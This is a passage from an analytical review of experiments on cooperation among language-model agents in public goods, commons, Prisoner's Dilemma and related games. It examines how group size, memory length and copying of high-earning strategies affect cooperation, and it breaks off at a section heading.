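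For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, welfare collapsed when about 40% of the strategies were Collective. The two GPT programs described earlier show how this can happen. The Collective program contributes as long as at least half the group did in the previous round. The Selfish program starts by defecting, but begins contributing after two rounds in which at least half its opponents contributed. The table shows the results for a group of 64 using only these two programs.

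| Collective agents | Selfish agents | What happens | Efficiency over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | Everyone contributes in rounds 3 to 19 | 92.5% |
| 31 | 33 | Nobody contributes after round 1 | 2.4% |

Changing one agent's program is enough to move a group between near-complete cooperation and none. The actual strategy sets are more varied, so cooperation declines less abruptly and at a somewhat lower Collective share. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, because its Selfish strategies contribute more readily.

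Willis and colleagues report no clear effect of group size in the public goods game. This makes sense for the printed Collective programs, since all three respond to the proportion of players who contributed, so they respond the same way to half of a group of 4 as to half of a group of 256. In a group of 64 GPT Collective programs, it would take 33 constant defectors to stop the others from contributing, compared with 3 in a group of 4.

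Size did matter in the other two games. In the collective-risk game, a group avoids the disaster if at least half its members contribute. When Selfish strategies were in the majority, welfare fell faster in larger groups. Chance may be part of the reason. If each player independently has a 40% probability of contributing, a group of four reaches its target of two contributors 52% of the time, but a group of 64 reaches its target of 32 only about 7% of the time. In a large group, the share of contributors is nearly always close to its average, so if that average is below the target, the group rarely reaches it.

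In the common-pool game, Claude's and GPT's all-Collective groups did well at every size, but their groups with a Selfish majority did worse as group size increased. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of strategies, but its groups of 64 reached only 50% efficiency even with no Selfish strategies.

The stock depends only on the proportion of agents who show restraint, so Gemini's decline must come from its strategies behaving differently in larger groups. Willis and colleagues asked for strategies based on the game's parameters, including the number of players, and Gemini may have written some programs that treat restraint as less worthwhile in a large group. The researchers do not identify the cause.

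### What changes as a group grows

Three things change with group size in these games, and not all of them make cooperation harder. The table uses a multiplier of 2 for the public goods game. The last column assumes each agent has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake each round.

| Group size | Return to a player from its own contributed point | Common-pool stock with one constant defector | Constant defectors the stock can survive | Expected round of the first mistake |
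|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 44% | 1 | 25 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 92% | 5 | 7 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 98% | 21 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 99.6% | 85 | 1 |

**The private return on contributing falls as the group grows.** In a group of n players, each point a player contributes returns 2/n points to that player, so the player loses half a point in a group of 4 and 0.97 points in a group of 64. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore gains more by defecting in a larger group.

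**In a larger group, a single exploiter does less harm to each of the others.** In a public goods game where everyone else contributes, one free-rider lowers each contributor's payoff from 2 to 1.5 in a group of 4, but only to 1.97 in a group of 64. The total harm does not shrink, because more players each lose a little. In the common-pool game, one constant defector barely affects the stock in a group of 64. At every group size, the stock survives only if fewer than a third of the agents defect, and it is almost empty when the share of defectors is close to a third.

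The same arithmetic weakens retaliation. A player who withholds its point reduces an exploiter's payoff by half a point in a group of 4 and by 0.03 points in a group of 64, so a large group needs many retaliators to make exploitation unprofitable. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* derives a group-size limit for one family of generous strategies. Each strategy has a parameter s between 0 and 1, which is lower for more generous strategies. A lone constant defector earns more than the players who use the strategy if the group has more than (2 − s)/(1 − s) members. For s = 0.9, the limit is 11 members.

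An exploiter's harm does not always shrink in this way. If a group has to reach an exact target, everyone can lose everything over a small shortfall, and survival depends on whether the others contribute more than they need to. In the catastrophe game of Huynh and colleagues, a Qwen3-235B agent that skips the last round leaves five Gemini agents 2 units short of the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents playing among themselves average 20.9 units each, 0.9 more than an equal share, so five of them would more than cover that gap. This fits the finding that groups of Claude agents could still reach the target with one Qwen agent among them. One generous member can also rescue the rest. Five Qwen agents reached the target in most games when they were joined by a single Grok 4.20 agent, which tends to contribute far more than its share.

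**Mistakes become more frequent.** If each of n agents has a 1% chance of slipping, the chance that nobody slips in a given round is 0.99ⁿ. The expected wait for the first slip is therefore

1/(1 − 0.99ⁿ) rounds.

If each agent has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in each round, the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average for 2 agents, 20 for 5 and 2 for 64. If everyone follows grim trigger, that slip ends cooperation for good, even with no exploiter in the group. The chance of getting through a 20-round game without a slip is 67% for a pair, 37% for a group of five and about three in a million for a group of 64.

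The effect of more frequent mistakes depends on how many the agents tolerate. Suppose instead that agents stop contributing only if more than a quarter of the group defected in the previous round. A group of four then collapses when two agents defect by mistake in the same round, which takes about 1,700 rounds on average. A group of 64 collapses only if 17 agents do so, which practically never happens. Larger groups are therefore more stable when agents tolerate a fixed proportion of defectors, although they are more fragile under strict rules.

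Large groups can still take longer to recover once cooperation has broken down. With Gemini's printed Collective program, cooperation returns only when more than half the players happen to contribute in the same round. While cooperation is down, about a third of the players contribute in each round on average. A group of four reaches that majority by chance within about ten rounds, but a group of 64 that has settled at this level would typically need hundreds.

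More elaborate strategies can restore cooperation after mistakes without leaving players open to exploitation. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) designed a strategy in which a player accepts punishment for its own errors, punishes defection and takes opportunities to recover. But the strategy requires memory of the previous 2n − 1 rounds, which is 3 rounds for two players and 127 for a group of 64. The games in these experiments are far shorter than 127 rounds.

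### When the benefits grow with the group

Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so the private return fell whenever the group grew. Their public goods results therefore can't separate the effect of having more players from the effect of a weaker incentive to contribute. Keeping the private return at 0.5 in a group of 64 would require a multiplier of 32. That would introduce another difference between group sizes, since full cooperation would then earn each player 32 points instead of 2.

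Experiments with people show that this choice can reverse the effect of group size. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, kept the private return at 0.5 and found that people contributed more in groups of 40 than in groups of 4. They also ran a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the benefit from full cooperation was the same for every group size, and people cooperated less in groups of 11 than in pairs. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* reviews earlier research and finds that cooperation falls with size when the multiplier is constant, mostly in groups of fewer than ten, and rises or stays the same when the private return is constant. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* hypothesizes that groups of intermediate size may cooperate most if benefits grow at first and then level off.

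Willis and colleagues' strategies could be used to test this for language models without querying the models again, because the programs take the group size and the multiplier as inputs. The printed programs suggest that results would differ between models. Gemini's Collective program divides the number of players by the multiplier to set the required number of contributing opponents. In a group of 64, that number is 32 with a multiplier of 2, but only two with a multiplier of 32. The Collective programs for Claude and GPT don't use the multiplier, so changing it would not affect how many exploiters they tolerate.

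## Does a longer memory of past defections erode cooperation?

In *The Memory Curse*, the most detailed experiment on this question, language-model agents usually cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. A longer record should never force an agent to cooperate less, because the agent can always ignore the older rounds.

### Seven models and four games

In each game, two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The history length, the number of past rounds an agent could see, ranged from 0 to 80. The researchers prompted agents to maximise their long-run payoff and told them that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. Agents wrote brief reasoning before each move. The experiment covered seven open-weight models, with three runs per setting.

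Two of the games were a Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The third was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, minus 2 points for the higher claimant and plus 2 for the lower. A player can therefore earn 6 by claiming 4 against a partner who claims 5. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth, called the Trust Game, was a two-player dilemma in which each player gets 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection.

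| Model and game | Cooperation with no history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9% | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
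| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The paper labels 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game "cursed", because cooperation fell as the history grew, and 10 "immune", because it stayed at 95% or more. The labels are rough, since Qwen in the Trust Game counts as immune even though its cooperation dipped to between 90% and 94% at history lengths of 3 to 10. Between lengths 2 and 80, cooperation in the cursed settings fell by 3 to 85 percentage points, and the average across all 28 settings fell from 77% to 50%.

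Even a fairly short record of past defections can erode cooperation. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's decline in the Prisoner's Dilemma came between three and five visible rounds, where its cooperation rate fell from 85% to 36%. A model's immunity can also depend on the game. Llama-3.3-70B was immune in three games, but its cooperation collapsed in the fourth.

Five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma once they had any history, but the temptation to defect may have been weaker than the paper describes. With no history, Mistral-7B cooperated 81.7% of the time and earned about 167 points. Under the printed payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0, a pair cooperating at that rate would average 181.7 points per player. The reported earnings fit a game in which the players' combined payoff is 200 points, rather than 300, when only one defects. If the exploited player got 0, as printed,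 the lone defector got 200, the same as it would have earned if both had cooperated.

### Why some memory helps

Cooperation usually failed when the models saw no history of past moves. Game theory predicts this, because the 500 rounds are then in effect 500 one-shot games. In the public goods game, six of the seven models contributed in at most 11% of rounds without that history.

Tit-for-tat requires seeing only the previous round, and with one round visible, all seven models cooperated at least 99% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One round wasn't always enough for cooperation in the other games. Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public good with one visible round but contributed 74% of the time with two.

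Why more history should then hurt cooperation is harder to explain. Agents may need to see a clean record before they cooperate with a partner. If two players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that their record contains no defection is 0.99⁴, or 96%, when they see two rounds, and 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 20%, when they see 80.

Recovery also gets much harder. Suppose that once trust has broken down, each player cooperates at random half the time until the visible record is clean. A clean two-round record appears after about 20 rounds on average, while a clean 80-round record would practically never appear. As in large groups, this problem comes from the strict rule. An agent that tolerated a fixed proportion of defections, such as a quarter, would be less likely to react to a single mistake with 80 rounds in view than with two.

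Theoretical results on memory also conflict, depending on the model's assumptions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Cooperation in Society*, strategies that use more than a partner's last move lead to more cooperation, especially if they use the full pattern of moves rather than just a count. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation*, by Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel, describes a model in which agents on a network learn from their own and their neighbours' experience, and societies with very limited memory cooperate more.

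### The human experiment

*The Memory Curse* compares its results with an experiment on people. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 368 students play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight, with a randomly chosen anonymous partner each round. Students could see between zero and four of their previous encounters with the current partner. Cooperation in the second half of the game was highest, at about 60%, when they could see two encounters, and was significantly lower when they could see none or four.

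Longer memory had two opposite effects. After seeing only defection, students who could see one encounter were more likely to try cooperating again than those who could see two or more. But students with longer memories were less likely to defect after seeing only cooperation. In the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to their data, the chance of such a defection is about 0.3ᴸ, where L is the number of visible encounters. That is 30% with one encounter, 9% with two and less than 1% with four.

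Memory therefore made both cooperation and conflict more stable. *The Memory Curse* cites the experiment as evidence that excessively long memory leads people to hold grudges. This overstates the result, because a memory of four encounters is not long and the experiment recorded choices rather than motives.

### Agents with different memories

When every agent in a game has a long memory, it is unclear who starts the decline. The researchers therefore paired an agent that could see 2 rounds with one that could see 80. Both had played the same rounds and differed only in how much of the record was in their prompts. These are the cooperation rates in the Trust Game:

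| Model | Both see 2 | Sees 2, partner sees 80 | Sees 80, partner sees 2 | Both see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 38.0% | 17.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 45.2% | 32.3% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 34.8% |

The agent with the longer memory always cooperated less than its partner. For every model except Mistral, the partner also cooperated less than it would have with another short-memory agent. These long-memory agents cooperated somewhat more with a short-memory partner than with another long-memory agent.

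The paper also reports "contagion" of distrust in groups of three playing the public goods game, but this is less convincing. When two of three GPT-OSS-20B agents had long memories, the group's cooperation rate was 15.9%, compared with 47.4% when all three had short ones. The two long-memory agents cooperated only 5.0% of the time, while the short-memory agent still cooperated 37.7% of the time. The short-memory agent's decline accounts for only about a tenth of the group's, and the same is true for Mistral. In both cases, nearly all of the group's decline came from the long-memory agents' own defections, with little sign that others followed them.

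The other three models give no clearer support. Llama-3.3-70B groups almost always cooperated, whatever the mix of memory lengths. Gemma's short-memory agent cooperated about as much with two long-memory agents as with two other short-memory agents. Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated about 90% of the time in both mixes, more than when all three agents had short memories (82.6%) or long ones (45.8%). The results also varied between experiments. GPT-OSS-20B groups with only long memories cooperated 5.2% of the time in the main experiment and 21.2% in this one, so an average over three runs can be far from the true rate.

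### Rewriting the record

Longer histories also make longer prompts, which might confuse a model whatever they contain. To test this, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game changed as follows:

| Model | All 80 rounds real | 20 real, 60 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | Only 2 rounds shown, both real |
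|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 24.8% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 18.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 53.8% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 45.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 29.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

Prompt length alone can't explain the decline, because all the 80-round records were about equally long. The last two columns show that all five models cooperated more with 78 invented cooperative rounds than with no older rounds, so the invented rounds did more than hide old defections. A long memory can therefore support cooperation if it contains enough cooperative rounds, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a long clean record makes people less likely to defect.

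It also helps to explain why runs with long histories sometimes ended very differently from one another. In the public goods game, the standard deviation of Llama-4-Scout's cooperation across runs was 0.2 points at a history length of 2 and 24 points at a length of 80. Agents with a long record keep seeing the early rounds, whether those happened to go well or badly.

Another version of this test used the Traveler's Dilemma. The invented rounds were either all mutual claims of 5 or a mix of mutual 5s and mutual 2s, in proportions based on the agents' actual claims. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the fully cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%, while the other three models' rates changed little or not at all.

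In the invented rounds with low claims, both players made the same claim and neither exploited the other. A record of mutual defection, without any betrayal, was therefore enough to reduce cooperation in two of the models.

### Removing the written reasoning

The researchers repeated the experiment with a prompt that asked only for the move, without reasoning. In the Trust Game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated every time, compared with 6.9% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%.

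These are the largest differences for each model, which the paper selects because some models cooperate fully in the easier games with or without reasoning. The average difference over all 28 settings is smaller. Without written reasoning, cooperation fell from 75% at length 2 to 60% at length 80, a drop of 15 points, compared with 27 points when the agents reasoned. Written reasoning therefore seems to worsen the decline, but much of the decline remains without it.

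The two GPT-OSS models account for much of the remaining decline in cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 90.6% to 1.6% even without written reasoning. These models are trained to reason before they answer, so they may have done so even when asked for only the move.

Without reasoning, other models often behaved in ways that barely depended on history. At almost every history length, Gemma claimed 5 points in practically every round of the Traveler's Dilemma and never contributed to the public good. The exception was length 3, where its contributions jumped to 79%, close to the 71% it reached with reasoning. Several other models' results at length 3 also look like those from the reasoning condition, so the researchers may have run that batch with the wrong prompt.

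### Training a model to look ahead

In the immune settings, the agents' reasoning had a higher ratio of words about the future and mutual benefit, such as "long-term" and "reputation", to words about risk and past patterns. To test whether this style of reasoning sustains cooperation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

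| Game, with 80 visible rounds | Original Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

Performance on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding hardly changed. The Traveler's Dilemma result was less stable than it appears in the table, because 12% to 25% of runs at some intermediate lengths still collapsed into low claims.

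The fine-tuned model may simply have learned to cooperate. The researchers selected training examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final move, but 98% of examples in that style ended in cooperation. Fine-tuning also raised cooperation at memory length 2, where a long record can't have been the problem. In the public goods game, for instance, cooperation rose from 74.9% to 99.9%.

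The transfer to other games makes it less likely that the model had only memorised a move. But in the printed prompts, the cooperative move is labelled A0 in every game except the Traveler's Dilemma, where it is A3, so only that game shows that the model did more than repeat the label from its training examples. A useful control would be to train a second copy on examples that end in cooperation equally often but justify it without mentioning the future.

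The researchers also did not test the fine-tuned model against an exploiter. Among copies that nearly always cooperate, a model that would respond to defection looks the same as one that would always tolerate it. If fine-tuning produced an unconditional cooperator, it removed the memory problem by making the model easy to exploit.

### Before and after post-training

In a follow-up, *Coopshift*, some of the same researchers examined where in training the problem arises (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026). They compared three stages of seven open-weight model families with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on examples of good responses; and a version trained further using preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played for 200 rounds with either 2 or 40 past rounds visible.

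Across six games with a clear cooperative move, the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 point for base models, 8 points at the second stage and 11 at the third. Every model at the two later stages cooperated less with the longer history, while five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more. *The Memory Curse* reported an average decline of about 24 points between history lengths 2 and 40, though with different models and a different set of games.

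The effect may be small for base models because some of them barely respond to the game, rather than because they handle history better. With 40 rounds visible, three of the seven base models contributed to the public good about 98% to 100% of the time, whether a contributed point returned 0.8 or 0.4 points to its owner, so they seem to have picked the same option regardless of the payoffs. A longer history can hardly change the behaviour of such models, and part of the increase after post-training may just reflect models starting to respond to the game.

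### Grievance, inference or copying?

The language analysis in *The Memory Curse* gives little support for calling its long-memory agents "grudge-holders". The researchers counted suspicious words, such as "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and cooperative words, such as "trust", "mutual" and "fair". As memory length increased from 2 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's suspicious words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9 per thousand, while its cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3. In the other four models, suspicious words stayed roughly constant and cooperative words also declined. If the agents were becoming more resentful, we would expect more suspicious language.

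Word counts are weak evidence of motive. The count of suspicious language includes the word "defection" even when an agent writes that there has been none. The separate count of forward-looking language includes phrases like "maintain cooperation", which come up most naturally when a group is already cooperating, so the language may reflect the state of the game rather than cause it. Some agents also mentioned past defections in about 90% of their reasoning and kept cooperating.

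A second explanation is that agents are drawing a reasonable inference from the evidence rather than holding a grudge. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be a permanent defector or a player who still cooperates 30% of the time. After two defections in a row, it should put the chance of a permanent defector at 1/(1 + 0.7²), or 67%. After ten it should be 97% sure, and after 80 practically certain. Cooperating to restart trust might be worthwhile after two defections but looks pointless after 80.

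Gemma's reasoning in the Trust Game fits this account fairly well. With two visible rounds, it switched to cooperation after its partner had defected, to try to disrupt the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, it kept defecting because of "the opponent's unwavering behavior". But the opponent was another copy of Gemma, which probably had a similar record and reached the same conclusion. Each copy treated the other's defection as a fixed trait, though it may have been a response to its own. That inference would be sound against a real exploiter, but here it kept two agents defecting when they might otherwise have cooperated.

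A third possibility is that the model copies the pattern in its prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes components of language models that find earlier occurrences of the current text and raise the probability of whatever followed them. A record with dozens of defections could therefore make another defection more likely without any reasoning about the partner. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model with 2 billion parameters became more certain of an action the more often that action appeared in the prompt, even when it earned a low reward. A version with 27 billion parameters largely avoided this.

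In one printed example from round 500 of the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning is a line copied from the record, after which it defects. Copying would also fit the tendency to repeat one's own last move, which Han and colleagues found in shorter games. It fits less well with the results for GPT-OSS-120B, whose cooperation declined about as severely as that of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in several games. Copying alone also doesn't explain why asking Llama-3.3-70B to reason reduced its cooperation from 100% to 6.9%.

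Replacing defections with cooperation in the record can't separate the three explanations, because it removes the grounds for resentment, the evidence about the partner and the pattern to copy all at once. Liu and colleagues ran a slightly sharper test, in which they showed or hid the record of a public goods game and told the model that the current round was the last. Withholding in the last round earns more points whatever the others do, so a player interested only in its own points has no need to predict their moves.

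Showing the record still reduced contributions, by an average of about 16 points for models at the second training stage and 12 at the third. Self-interested inference can't easily explain this. The remaining explanations are copying, resentment or a sense that one should contribute only if others do. But the effect varied widely between model families, and hiding the record also shortened the prompt, which could account for some of the difference.

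Newer methods could measure beliefs directly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treats forming a belief about other players, updating it and acting on it as separate steps that can each go wrong. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) interrupts a model partway through its reasoning in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and measures both the move it is leaning towards and its belief about the opponent. Applying this method with records of different lengths could show whether the belief changes before the move does, as the inference account predicts. If the model leaned towards defection without expecting the partner to defect, copying or resentment would be a more likely explanation.

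### Exploiters, newer models and other kinds of memory

*The Memory Curse* included no planted exploiter. The defections came from copies of the same model, so the results show how members of a group can lose trust in one another but provide little evidence about how memory affects their response to an outsider. Fontana and colleagues varied how much history models saw when playing against a constant defector, and one of their three models showed the opposite pattern. Llama 2 kept defecting when it saw only the last 10 rounds, but when it saw the whole game it drifted back to full cooperation, which only lowered its score. The amount of history made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

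A short memory also has a weakness that may not show up in games between copies. Suppose an exploiter repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once, while its partner remembers only the last two rounds and stops cooperating only after two defections in a row. The partner will never stop cooperating. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the exploiter averages 3.67 points a round and the partner 2, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation. An agent with a longer memory could notice that a third of the exploiter's moves were defections.

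Both memory studies used models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, and neither included a leading commercial model. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek agents with and without a full interaction history, but it measured how often agents did each other favours that bypassed the intended workflow, which is not a social dilemma. With the full history, the rate rose from 71% to 87.5% for Gemini, fell slightly for GPT and hardly changed for DeepSeek. These results at least suggest that the effect of memory still differs between models.

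There also seems to be no published test of whether the problem persists when agents work from a summary of past rounds or retrieve only a few of them. Such a test would help distinguish between the explanations too. If a one-sentence summary that the partner defected in 60 of the last 80 rounds reduced cooperation as much as the full record, copying would be an unlikely cause, because the summary contains no long run of defections to continue. If the summary had little effect, copying would be much more plausible than either inference or resentment.

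## Can exploiters take over when agents copy whoever earns most?

An exploiter spreads only if other agents copy it, so it can do great damage in one game and still vanish from the population. If agents copy whoever earns most, the exploiter has to earn more than they do. In a shared commons, it always harvests more than the restrained agents beside it, so copying favours it however poor everyone becomes. In games between pairs, retaliation can leave the exploiter earning less than cooperative agents.

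### When a rare strategy spreads

Let a(X, Y) be the average payoff per round of strategy X against strategy Y. Suppose nearly everyone in a large population uses a resident strategy R, and a few agents use a new strategy M. Almost every opponent then uses R, so M spreads if

a(M, R) > a(R, R).

If these two payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on the occasional games between two M players, and M spreads if a(M, M) > a(R, M). A resident strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare strategy can spread against it.

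In a small population, the residents' games with the newcomer also count. If n agents all play each other, a single M player earns a(M, R), while each resident earns

[a(R, M) + (n − 2) a(R, R)] / (n − 1).

When 12 agents play 1,000-round games with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a constant defector among 11 unconditional cooperators earns 5 points a round while they average 2.73, so it invades. Among 11 tit-for-tat players, the defector earns 5 points in the first round of each game and 1 point in every later round. It averages about 1.00 points a round, while they average 2.82.

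### The Moran process and who does the copying

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, modelled copying with the Moran process, a standard simulation of evolution in a small population:

1. Every agent plays every other agent, and its total payoff is its fitness.
2. The simulation picks an agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, whatever that agent earned.
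4. These steps repeat until all agents are of the same type.

There is no mutation, so a type that dies out never returns. A lone agent that earns exactly as much as the others has a 1 in 12 chance of taking over a population of 12 by luck, and one that earns less will sometimes take over too.

With language-model agents, people would do much of the copying. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, suggest that users might switch to another agent when theirs does worse than their peers', or that providers might change the prompt or underlying model of agents that underperform. Either could harm the group without intending to, just by choosing whatever gets better results.

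### Aggressive prompts in pairwise games

In 2025, Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 of each. Each agent in the Moran process had one of these three types and drew a new strategy of that type for every match. In populations that started with four agents of each type, the aggressive type took over in 4% to 19% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with the 33% expected if all types earned the same.

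Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash), and raised the number of runs per setting from 100 to 500. The study used three prompt styles: default, which describes the game directly; prose, which disguises it as a situation such as a trade negotiation; and self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own strategy. Without noise, the aggressive type took over in 2% to 27% of balanced runs. The cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type in the other two.

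The payoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why aggression usually failed.

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, default prompt | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Cooperative, default prompt | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Aggressive, self-refined | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| Cooperative, self-refined | 2.77 | 3.00 |

With the default prompt, one aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones earns 1.89. Each cooperative agent earns 2.98 against the ten other cooperative agents and 1.89 against the aggressive one, an average of 2.88. The aggressive agent earns far less, so it cannot invade. After self-refinement, the aggressive agent earns 2.82 and each cooperative agent earns 2.98. The aggressive agent still earns less, but the difference is so small that luck can often outweigh it.

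We can calculate how often. Let rᵢ be a cooperative agent's payoff divided by an aggressive agent's when there are i aggressive agents. The chance that a single aggressive agent takes over a population of 12 is then

1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r₁₁).

If every ratio is 1, this gives 1/12. The table compares the results for Claude with the rates that Zúñiga Bolívar observed. The calculation treats neutral agents as cooperative because the two groups' strategies behave similarly.

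| Aggressive agents at the start | Equal payoffs | Default, calculated | Default, observed | Self-refined, calculated | Self-refined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.2% | not tested | 5% | not tested |
| 4 | 33% | 2% | 2% | 23% | 23% |
| 8 | 67% | 13% | 12% | 54% | 59% |

The average payoffs therefore explain the outcomes well. Self-refinement raises a lone aggressive agent's chance of taking over about 25-fold, from roughly 1 in 470 to 1 in 19.

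The refined strategies are also much less exploitative. With the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than its aggressive ones, compared with 16 points after refinement. A population of refined aggressive agents earns 2.43 points a round, while an unrefined one earns 1.00, so a takeover by refined agents would do less damage.

Both experiments may underestimate the danger from a single, highly effective exploiter. Agents inherit an attitude and then draw one of 25 strategies at random for each match, so selection depends on how well the aggressive strategies do on average. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study the typical effect of a prompt. If users could copy the exact program that earned most, one effective strategy could spread even if the other 24 were poor.

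### Noise and aggressive majorities

The results change when each player has a 10% chance in each round of making the opposite of its intended move. The table shows how often the aggressive type took over in some of Zúñiga Bolívar's settings. The majority runs began with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral.

| Model and prompt | Balanced | Balanced, noise | Majority | Majority, noise |
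|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, default | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prose | 24% | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| Equal payoffs | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In balanced populations, noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve settings. Most takeover rates stayed below what equal payoffs would produce, so noise usually removed the cooperators' advantage without giving aggressive agents one. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt is the clearest exception.

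The payoffs reported by Willis and colleagues suggest that, under noise, cooperative agents lost most of their advantage over aggressive ones by retaliating against each other's mistakes. When noise was added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's default strategies, aggressive agents earned about the same against cooperative ones (1.45, up from 1.42), but two cooperative agents earned only 2.07 from each other, down from 2.99. The pattern was milder with GPT-4o, where aggressive agents gained 0.08 and cooperative pairs lost 0.38. Willis and colleagues suggest instead that noise masks aggression: agents have less reason to retaliate against a defection that might be an accident, so aggressive agents can get away with more.

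An aggressive majority can also sustain itself without noise if aggression is the best reply to aggression. With the prose prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies earn 1.29 against each other, while a cooperative strategy earns 0.99 against them. In the starting population with eight aggressive agents, an aggressive agent averages 1.43 and a cooperative one 1.33. If chance reduces the aggressive agents to six, with three of each of the other types, the cooperative agent earns more, averaging 1.57 to the aggressive agent's 1.50. The population therefore starts close to a tipping point, which fits the aggressive takeover rate of 65%, almost the same as for equal payoffs.

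Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no such trap with the default prompt. A lone cooperative agent among 11 aggressive ones earns 1.89, while the aggressive agents average about 1.08. The model's aggressive strategies return to cooperation often enough with a cooperative partner to give that agent the higher payoff, but they hardly ever do so with each other. Cooperative agents can therefore invade, and the aggressive majority won only 12% of the time.

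These results come from one set of strategies per model and prompt, and a new set might behave differently. Each developer's model also translated its own strategies into code, so differences between developers may partly reflect differences in how the models wrote the code.

### Why harsh retaliation is a poor long-run defence

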